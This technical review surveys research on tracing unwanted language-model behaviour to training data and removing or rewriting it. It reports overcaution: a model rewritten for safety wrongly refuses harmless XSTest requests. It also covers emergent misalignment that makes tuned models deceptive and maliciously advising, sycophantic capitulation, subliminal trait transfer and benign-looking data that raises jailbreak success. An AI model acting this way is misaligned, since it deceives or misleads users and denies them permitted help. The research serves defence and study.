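A developer whose model insults its users needs to find the data that caused the insults (attribution), then choose a training set that produces a model without them (selection). Results are often disappointing with the obvious approach, which is to rank the training data by influence on the bad behaviour, delete the highest-ranked examples and train again. The cause may be the deletion more than the ranking.

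### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried deleting the training documents that seemed to contribute most to toxic output. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text. Their target set came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings and continuations, and contained only continuations that the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training document raised the probability of those continuations, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

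Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%. Some of this damage probably came from halving the training text, regardless of which documents attribution selected.

The scores carried information about toxicity, but the researchers lost most of it by adding them up over whole documents. Suppose an ordinary article has 2,000 tokens that each score 0.01, because any fluent English helps a model to write a fluent insult. Its total is 20. A forum page of the same length has ten abusive tokens that score 1 each, and the rest score zero, so its total is 10. The article ranks higher, although deleting it would remove no abuse. Deleting the forum page would remove the abuse, but also 1,990 harmless tokens.

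IF-Guide, the method that Coalson and colleagues developed in response, works with tokens instead:

1. Average the loss gradients over the toxic continuations, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Words such as "the" help with both kinds of continuation, so most of their influence cancels out.
2. Score token *j* of document *i* by

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_{ij};\theta)$$

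3. Rank documents by how many of their tokens score in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores.
4. Go down the ranking and mark each of these tokens, along with its neighbour on either side, until 2% of all tokens are marked.
5. Train a new model with the loss

$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log P(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j};\theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log P(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j};\theta)$$

Here *Tᵢ* is the set of marked tokens in document *i*. If λ is 0, the marked tokens serve only as context for later tokens. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1, so training makes the marked tokens less probable.

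They compared IF-Guide with two content filters. One replaced documents containing words from a banned list, and the other replaced documents that Detoxify rated as toxic. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Model | No filter | Word filter | Detoxify filter | IF-Guide | Perplexity, no filter | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
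| Pythia 160M | 56.0 | 39.0 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 57.5 | 42.4 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 59.1 | 44.8 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.3 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

IF-Guide also did much better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers and left toxicity between 33% and 48%. But IF-Guide made the larger models substantially less fluent. Llama's perplexity rose by 29%, more than the smallest Pythia's did when it lost half its documents. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the larger models had too little training data. When they instead applied IF-Guide while training finished models further, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 8 and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

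The table probably overstates the benefit, because Detoxify both selected the target examples and scored the results. IF-Guide still did best on a second classifier, built to detect implied insults and stereotypes, but by a smaller margin. The figures for Pythia 1B were 56% with no filter, 41% with the Detoxify filter and 23% with IF-Guide.

### How much of the gain came from finding the right tokens

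A test on Pythia 410M separates the effect of finding the tokens from the effect of penalising them. Ignoring the marked tokens lowered toxicity from 57.5% to 26% and left perplexity unchanged. Penalising them lowered toxicity to about 9%. Removal therefore worked quite well even without the penalty, once it was precise enough.

In terms of influence functions, ignoring a token reduces its weight from 1 to 0, and penalising it reduces the weight further, to −λ. If the effect were linear, a weight of −1 would lower toxicity twice as much as a weight of 0. It lowered toxicity about 1.5 times as much, though the reduction couldn't have doubled without toxicity falling below zero. Influence scores are derived for tiny changes in weight, but they were still a usable guide when the weight changed by 2 (λ = 1). They were not usable for a change of 2.5 (λ = 1.5), because with λ above 1 training broke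 down and the models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

The method is also sensitive to how it treats neighbouring tokens. Toxicity was 43% with no neighbours marked, 9% with one marked on each side, and 45% with two on each side. Only 1% of tokens can score in the top 1%, so at least half of the 2% marked for suppression must have been chosen for their position near a high-scoring token rather than for their own score.

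Ignoring the marked tokens worked better than the Detoxify filter on the same model (26% against 33%), but the filter replaces whole documents, and a classifier that flags individual tokens might work just as well. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study does not rule this out, especially if the compute IF-Guide uses for scoring is counted. Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 processor, or 7.5 hours with the smallest Pythia model as a proxy and some other speedups.

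Suppressing text during training also differs from never training on it. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal states that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the IF-Guide model's states backwards along this direction, every prompt produced toxic text. This suggests the model had learned to avoid toxic text but could still produce it.

### Attributing misbehaviour to an internal direction

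Toxic training text resembles the behaviour it causes. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data makes a model misbehave broadly, is harder to trace. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also became deceptive and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Searching the training data for text similar to that advice would not find the insecure code.

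Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scoring data against individual answers makes the search harder. In one test, a tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data on subjects such as legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues instead use a direction *v* in the model's internal state that represents a trait, such as "evil". If *a*(*x*) is the state while the model processes a test answer *x*, the score of a training example *z* is

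$$s(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v^{\top} a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

which estimates how much extra weight on *z* would move the state towards the trait.

They also tested two approximations that need no gradients. Projection Difference measures how far the training answer lies along *v* and subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to that instruction. Vector Filter skips the subtraction. If a training answer measures 5 and the model's own answer measures 4.8, Vector Filter gives a score of 5 and Projection Difference gives 0.2. The lower score is more sensible because the model already answers that way and has little left to learn.

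Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and about 1,170 with either gradient method, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, fine-tuned the model again, and had another model rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a higher evil rating than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, while the selected examples gave ratings roughly ten times as high.

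The approximations worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the trait. On faulty mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The ranking of methods also changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on two of the datasets, and Vector Filter did well with Llama 3.1 8B. A developer might reasonably start with the fast approximations and use gradients when the suspect data look nothing like the trait.

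The fast methods also worked on ordinary data. Tuning a Qwen2 model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on instruction-following and its evil score was 0.8, although the differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale.

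All of these scores depend on finding the right direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model tuned on insecure code and removed it from the same base model tuned on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A direction taken from a different dataset could therefore give a misleading ranking. In the same paper, recasting advice as code, or code as advice, sharply reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

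### Ranking examples that are all bad

Half the data in Kowal and colleagues' datasets was harmless, so a method could do well just by separating good examples from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by using only bad advice. They tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples about careers, and did the same for cars and education. They asked the model each of 44 questions ten times, and a judge model rated every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, with answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

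They used EK-FAC to rank examples by their effect on these answers. The main baseline was WildGuard, the safety classifier, which recognised every example as harmful but gave some a higher probability of harm than others. They trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data. The results for career advice were:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
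| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The contrast was larger in small training sets. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. Training on the most influential tenth of the data gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The influence scores were also informative for the tenths in between.

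A language-model judge also rated how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident each example was, and how vulnerable the user seemed. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate. Selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Some examples may be influential partly because they teach the bad advice itself more effectively. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad advice within the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

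Rankings from one model were also less useful for another. Across models, influence scores for the car advice mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and some correlations for the other two subjects were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. OLMo's own scores worked best for filtering OLMo's data.

This is good evidence that influence scores distinguish between examples that look equally bad, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to fix the model. The model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after the worst fifth of its data was removed. A developer who wanted a safe model would remove all 5,900 examples, and WildGuard would be enough to find them.

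### Rewriting influential examples

Deleting or penalising a training example changes its weight but not its text. In instruction tuning, a developer can also keep the instruction and write a new response. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these changes on the same examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the tuning data with EK-FAC and took 2.5% of it from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses with abstentions or direct answers. They did the same to random examples and kept the data order the same in every run.

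Deletion and doubling had weak, erratic effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting moved the models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The researchers then repeated the test on refusals of unsafe requests, using OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores for handling harmful jailbreak prompts safely, where the unmodified model scored 0.792:

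| Change to 2.5% of the data | Highest influence on refusal | Lowest influence on refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Rewriting influential examples as refusals made the model safer, while rewriting random ones barely changed it. Rewriting random examples so that they complied reduced safety about as much as doing the same to the most influential ones. On another safety test, HarmBench, however, rewriting the influential examples reduced safety more (a score of 0.416, against 0.631 for random examples).

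The safer model also refused too much. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that a model may mistake for dangerous ones, its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

The abstention examples suggest why rewriting works. Many examples at both ends of the ranking involve questions that may be unanswerable. In one low-influence example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them confidently. The model may hardly change if this example is deleted, because many others like it remain. Rewriting the response gives the model an example of abstaining on the kind of question where it should.

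The researchers also chose examples for which the model's internal states most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the responses as abstentions helped much less, probably because many already were abstentions.

### Which changes an influence score can predict

An influence score estimates the effect of a small change in the weight of an example as it stands. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the estimated contribution of instruction *x* with response *y* to the wanted behaviour. To a first approximation,

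$$\text{effect of deleting} = -s(x,y), \qquad \text{effect of rewriting} = s(x,y') - s(x,y)$$

where *y*′ is the new response. If an example scores −1 and its rewritten version would score 4, deleting it gains 1 and rewriting it gains 5. If another scores 2 and its rewritten version would score 5, deleting it loses 2 but rewriting it gains 3. Examples at both ends of a ranking can therefore be worth rewriting, even though a developer should delete only those at one end.

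The original score *s*(*x*, *y*) gives no information about *s*(*x*, *y*′). It may still help to find promising instructions, as it did for Luo and colleagues, but this is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the formula. A developer who plans to rewrite data should also score the new responses. Luo and colleagues did this afterwards and found that the scores rose, and those of the lowest-scoring examples changed sign. The formula is still only a local estimate, so the developer also needs to retrain the model and compare the result with that of making the same change to random examples. Deletion needs the same check because it is also a much larger change than the score describes.

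### When a content filter is enough

A content classifier is enough when the harm is visible in the text and the developer can do without everything it flags. It doesn't need an example of the trained model misbehaving. In DATE-LM, the classifier WildGuard beat gradient scores at finding unsafe answers. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC, which uses gradients. EK-FAC was still at least as good at choosing what to remove, but a developer who only wanted the bad advice gone would have little reason to compute gradients.

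Content filters are less useful when harmful examples look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on a model tuned on these examples, compared with 13% on a model tuned on 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

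Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 tuning set. They saved compute by taking gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so the job took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds a misleading string of text to a prompt, by up to 22%, and worked better than filtering with a language-model judge. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few people would think to look for. Most of the researchers work at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

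They also tested whether gradients can link insecure code to the broader misbehaviour it causes. In a tuned Mistral model, insecure code matched the model's harmful answers better than secure code did in 86.5% of random pairs. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In some models, the link may be too weak to identify individual examples.

### When no single example is to blame

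Sometimes the cause is spread across so many examples that ranking them doesn't help either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Only 11 of the 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs, chosen by an attribution method that had worked for other behaviours, made little difference.

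Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the choice of models that wrote the answers, rather than to individual documents. In half of the pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and DPO trained Olmo on that difference. When the researchers trained 15 more models with different pairs of writers, the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

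A related effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard case, where a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model tuned on those numbers starts to favour cats. The title attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may not occur with other tuning methods.

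*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that one model's preference for dolphins passed to a second model trained on the first model's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. The second model expressed the preference 19 percentage points more often, and 18 points more often even when the text contradicted it. The evidence is limited to pairs of the same model, but a filter that looks for mentions of the trait would miss such data. The paper suggests recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

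For Olmo 3, such a test would have found the problem before training. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, sycophancy fell to 0.6%. That would be a poor remedy, because it also teaches the model to prefer worse answers. Drawing the answers from many models is more practical. Training only on the half of the data made that way raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the original training did.
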